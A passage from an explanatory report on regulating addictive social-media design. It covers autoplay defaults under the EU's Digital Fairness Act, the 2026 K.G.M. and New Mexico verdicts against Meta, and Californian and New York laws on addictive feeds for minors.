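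Another difficulty is that people who keep deciding to stop and failing can undo their decision when they want one more episode, if they can turn autoplay back on in two taps. A delay until the next day, like the one in *Digital Addiction*, would make the switch much more useful to users who ask for the delay and wouldn't affect anyone else.

A switch in a menu does not help people who have never thought about autoplay, some of whom would keep it and some of whom would be glad to lose it. To reach them, a service could ask every new user whether videos should play automatically, with neither answer selected in advance. A single question at sign-up is less of a nuisance than a banner on every website, although people in a hurry to see their first video may not give it much thought.

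### What a protective default would change

The Commission considered going further. BHRRC's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*, which draws on the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that in early 2025 the options included disabling addictive features by default. Domínguez de Olazábal explains that the impact assessment rejected this for the general population, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She counters that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and the figure excludes those who opposed action.

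Experiments help estimate how much turning autoplay off by default could shorten viewing. Only 0.72% of people hid Meta's like counts when they had to find the setting, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. In the Netflix experiment, turning autoplay off shortened each session by 17.6 minutes. If people treated autoplay as they treated like counts, and turning it off had the same effect as in the Netflix experiment, the average session would be about 8 seconds shorter if users had to find the setting and about 6 minutes shorter if autoplay were off by default. The real effects would differ, because people who leave autoplay off may be those who watch least anyway. The 35% figure does have some support, since about a third of the Netflix participants who had tried watching without autoplay planned to keep it off.

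The consumer experience is a poor reason to reject having autoplay off by default, because with a good switch, anyone who wanted it back could restore it in a few seconds. The loss to businesses could be much larger. Some of the lost revenue would come from viewing that people wanted, because some who would enjoy autoplay would never get round to turning it on.

A protective default also relies on people leaving a setting alone, though officials choose it instead of the company. But when autoplay is off by default, people who never think about settings get several chances to stop in an evening, whether or not they take them.

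This decision is in some tension with the Commission's case against Meta, in which the Commission suggested disabling autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The difference is defensible because the case concerns two very large platforms where the Commission says it has found evidence of risk, while the Digital Fairness Act would also apply to a small language-learning app whose users like their streaks and might need them to keep practising. A rule could reflect this by requiring protective defaults for autoplay and infinite scroll, which remove stopping points, while letting users turn streaks on or off.

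Companies would then have an incentive to ask users to turn the features back on. The blacklist would forbid repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, but a person who has left autoplay off because it came that way hasn't made a decision. A company could argue that it was only asking for a first decision, and keep asking. If legislators want a protective default to last, they would have to extend the ban on nagging to cover people who haven't made a choice.

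## American juries, state laws and free speech

Two American juries found against social media companies in March 2026, eight months before the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles for harming her, and the state of New Mexico sued Meta in Santa Fe over harm to the state's children. K.G.M. had to show that the companies' conduct had injured her, whereas the Commission can win a case by showing that a company handled a risk badly.

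### One user against Instagram and YouTube

K.G.M. said the apps' design had caused her depression, anxiety and compulsive use, according to a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides predict how similar ones will go. The connected Californian cases have about 1,600 plaintiffs, according to an article on longform.social.

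Under product liability law, a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the jury never considered such a claim, because the court held that social media platforms aren't products. K.G.M. instead had to prove negligence, which meant showing that the companies owed her a duty of care, that they did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this harmed her.

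K.G.M. could win on either of two claims, negligent design or failure to warn. For the warning claim, the *Verdict Form for Meta* required jurors to decide whether Meta had failed to warn adequately of a danger, whether a reasonable platform would have given an adequate warning, and whether Meta's failure was a "substantial factor" in harming her.

After eight days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google negligent in their design and in failing to warn. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for it and for the punitive damages. Both companies appealed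 in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported.

### Why sue over design?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of weight-loss videos, she can't hold Instagram liable merely for hosting them.

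Courts commonly apply the law as a three-part test. A company is immune if it provides an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else supplied the content. Instagram plainly meets the first condition and usually the third, so plaintiffs dispute the second. They argue that the company broke a duty that any app designer has, whatever people post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an important precedent, parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were complaining about the filter and its incentive to drive fast, not about anyone's post.

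According to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, K.G.M.'s lawyers similarly objected to scrolling without stopping points, autoplay that continues without a new decision, and recommendations chosen to hold attention. Kuhl accepted that other people's videos must be part of the cause of compulsive scrolling, but didn't think this gave the companies immunity. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which let the case go to trial, she allowed Meta to argue that content had injured K.G.M., but noted that courts have rejected immunity based solely on content being a necessary cause. At the trial, she repeatedly told jurors not to consider content in deciding liability, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

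Jurors can follow that instruction more easily for some features than for others. Researchers can test autoplay without changing the videos, as in the Netflix experiment, but a recommendation system works by choosing which videos to show. It is therefore nearly impossible for a juror to blame the system while ignoring what it recommended.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is another obstacle to claims about ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, as a newspaper editor does. But the Court expressly did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond solely to how users act online. A feed that only maximises watch time may therefore have less protection than one that applies editorial standards. Real feeds do some of both, so lawyers on each side have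 grounds for argument.

A company that calls its feed its own speech also risks weakening its defence under Section 230, which covers only content from others. In 2024 a federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok, whose algorithm had promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. The decision doesn't bind courts in California or New Mexico. Companies can also argue free speech and Section 230 as alternative defences, and they still do.

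### What Meta's documents described

New Mexico's case had two stages. The jury decided whether Meta had misled people about its platforms, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided whether the platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. His ruling, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), draws on several internal documents:

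- **An internal report on Meta's features.** Witnesses testified that it showed Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like".
- **A May 2020 presentation, "Teen Fundamentals".** It described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and noted that the part of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight was still maturing. One graphic had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.
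- **An August 2022 presentation, "Late Night Use".** It reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when they should probably have been asleep.
- **A June 2023 presentation.** It stated that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".

The 2020 graphic comes closest to describing a habit, since a notification is a cue and a session is the response. It shows that Meta understood the connection, though an employee could have drawn the same arrows to argue for sending fewer notifications. The student magazine Her Campus reports a clearer sign of intent, a goal of raising average daily use of Instagram from 40 minutes to 46 by 2026. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified for the state that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. He said it could instead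 measure long-term value or ask users more often what they valued.

None of these documents shows how many teenagers became ill because of the design. The 18.3% figure measures behaviour rather than harm, and a company can know that a feature keeps people in a session longer without knowing how the extra time affects them.

### Separating the app from everything else

The judge in the New Mexico case against Meta told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used its platforms because the company hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used them if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The verdict was about deception, and a teenager could count towards the total without having suffered any psychological harm.

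The nuisance claim did require evidence of harm. Zachary Ward, the state's statistical expert, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and a review of medical studies to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. He attributed 26% of cases of depressive symptoms to social media, and 40% of disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

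Such estimates depend on separating cause from correlation. Suppose half of a state's teenagers use social media heavily, and 40% of them have symptoms of depression, compared with 30% of the rest. The overall rate is 35%. If heavy use causes the whole difference, ending it would lower the rate to 30% and prevent one case in seven. If unhappy teenagers scroll more because they are unhappy, ending it would prevent none, but the survey results would be the same. Ward adjusted for the other factors the survey recorded, but that helps only if the survey recorded the important ones.

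Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including internal documents and testimony from teachers and doctors. He also remarked that three of these experts don't regularly treat patients. That is a poor reason to discount them on this question, because a psychiatrist sees the teenagers who are struggling and has no comparison group.

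Deactivation experiments suggest smaller effects than Ward's. If 35% of teenagers had symptoms and teenagers' mood improved by 0.06 standard deviations, as adults' did when they left Facebook, the rate would fall to about 33%, preventing roughly 6% of cases. Years of use in adolescence could easily do more harm than six weeks off one platform would reveal. Still, the gap between 6% and 26% is large enough that Ward's percentages deserve less confidence than the judge gave them.

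The legal test is much easier to meet than a scientific one. Under New Mexico's standard instruction on causation, which Biedscheid used as a guide, a cause need not be the only explanation and can combine with others. Meta pointed to poverty, violence and other platforms, and the judge agreed that these mattered. But a defendant must take an injured person as it finds them, so a teenager's existing vulnerability is no excuse for harming them. In Los Angeles, jurors likewise had to decide only whether the companies' conduct was a substantial factor, and *Verdict Form* then required them to divide responsibility by percentage. The 70% they assigned to Meta is a judgement about blame and could not have been measured.

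### An order that leaves the feed alone

In August, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, as Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*, reported. He shortened the programme from 15 years to five and reduced the sum because other companies shared responsibility. (A $25 billion judgment against Meta in New Mexico in October came from a separate case about privacy and content moderation.)

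The judge also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month. Autoplay, infinite scroll and the recommendation algorithms can stay as they are. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the changes and that Meta plans to appeal.

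The judge had found that these features make it very hard for many teenagers to stop scrolling. He did not restrict them because they directly affect how Meta presents other people's posts, which raises problems under Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also reasoned that restricting Meta but not TikTok or YouTube could unreasonably damage Meta's business. The competition argument is sensible, but the content argument is stronger for recommendations than for autoplay.

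Stopping notifications at night removes a cue, so it could weaken a habit without requiring self-control. But messages from people a teenager already knows are exempt, and these may be the most important cues. The monthly time limit averages three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users. Someone who spent 290 minutes a day on Facebook, the threshold for the heaviest 1% of its teenage users in New Mexico, would reach the limit on the 19th day and have no access until the next month.

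Biedscheid relied on information to address the features he left alone. Teenagers will see a banner with links to safety pages at least once a week, and new users will see a daily screen for 30 days explaining such things as rabbit holes. This may help parents, and teenagers who don't know the risks. But the failure of the deliberation message in Grüning and colleagues' experiment suggests that information is a weak remedy for habit. The law seems to make it the easiest remedy to order, even though it is the least suited to the problem.

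### State laws on addictive feeds

A legislature can regulate every company at once, which would address the judge's concern about competition. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for people under 18. Both laws define these, in similar terms, as feeds that recommend, select or prioritise users' posts based wholly or partly on information associated with the user or the user's device. There are exceptions, such as search results and posts from accounts the user has asked to see.

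This definition concerns personalisation and doesn't mention engagement or compulsion. A feed ranked by what a teenager had said they wanted in surveys would probably count as addictive, while an endless chronological feed with autoplay would not. The definition is easy to enforce, because an inspector only needs to know what data the ranking uses, but it would discourage some of the alternatives to engagement-based ranking that researchers have proposed.

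Under both laws, a company needs a parent's consent to give a minor such a feed or to send notifications overnight. California's law also covers notifications during school hours, and it requires default settings that limit a child to one hour of the feed a day and hide like counts. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the state's restrictions take effect 180 days after she issues the final rules.

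NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged California's law in federal court. In December 2024 a judge blocked the limits on notifications but let the restriction on feeds stand. In September 2025 an appeals court also let the feed restriction stand, but blocked the rule on like counts, which it considered a restriction on the content of speech. The rulings are preliminary, but they are almost the reverse of the New Mexico order.

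| For minors | New Mexico order | Federal rulings on SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feeds | Left alone | Restriction stands |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Restriction blocked |
| Notifications at night and in school hours | Mostly banned | Restriction blocked |

Judge Biedscheid thought like counts and notifications had the least to do with content, whereas the appeals court treated a like count as information that a platform communicates. Neither court had to follow the other, and the cases differed, since Biedscheid was correcting harm he had found and the appeals court was reviewing a statute. Even so, the decisions leave it unclear which features a state may restrict.

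The appeals court upheld the restriction on feeds mainly because NetChoice had challenged it as a whole. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so each company would have to defend its own feed. This may explain why Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits in November 2026 against a newer Californian law, Assembly Bill 1709 (Bonk, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok are all suing California*).

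The new law bars companies from offering addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay to anyone under 16, and requires them to take reasonable measures to check users' ages. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the companies argue the law violates both the First Amendment and Section 230. TikTok compares how it selects content for its feed to how bookstores and television networks select what to offer, and complains that the law takes decisions away from parents. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considered the bill so broad that it would amount to banning teenagers from social media.

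TikTok's bookstore comparison fairly describes a feed that someone curates, but a bookseller doesn't rearrange the shelves according to how long each customer looks at a cover. The comparison also doesn't help defend autoplay. A court could uphold the rule on autoplay and strike down the one on feeds, which would at least reflect the difference between delivering a video and choosing it.

### What one case can show about everyone else

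Even an accurate estimate for a population may not settle an individual case. If Ward is right about depression, there is a 26% chance that a randomly chosen New Mexico teenager with symptoms wouldn't have had them without social media. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that their claims are more likely than not to be true, so none of these teenagers would win a case on that figure alone. Among 10,000 such teenagers, though, it would mean that 2,600 had avoidable symptoms. K.G.M. needed evidence about her own life, such as how she had used the apps and what had happened to her.

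Her verdict is equally limited as evidence about other users. Lawyers don't pick plaintiffs at random, and a finding that one person was badly harmed shows almost nothing about how many others were. Lawsuits also miss people whose losses are too small to sue over, who may be most of the people engagement optimisation affects. But a trial can establish what a company knew, because the court can force the company to hand over documents that researchers would never see.

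Verdicts still influence companies beyond the individual case. If all 1,600 plaintiffs in the connected cases won as much as K.G.M., the total would be $9.6 billion. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, ending a trial over teenage addiction and settling claims by nearly every state, according to Ortutay. A settlement of that size can change a product, but it does not establish whether the product caused the harm.

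California's new law might give better evidence, if it survives. Researchers could compare teenagers just under 16, who would lose these features, with those just over 16, who would keep them. Some would lie about their age, and a 15-year-old's older friends would still be scrolling, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. But it would cover ordinary users, including those who had never considered their scrolling a problem.
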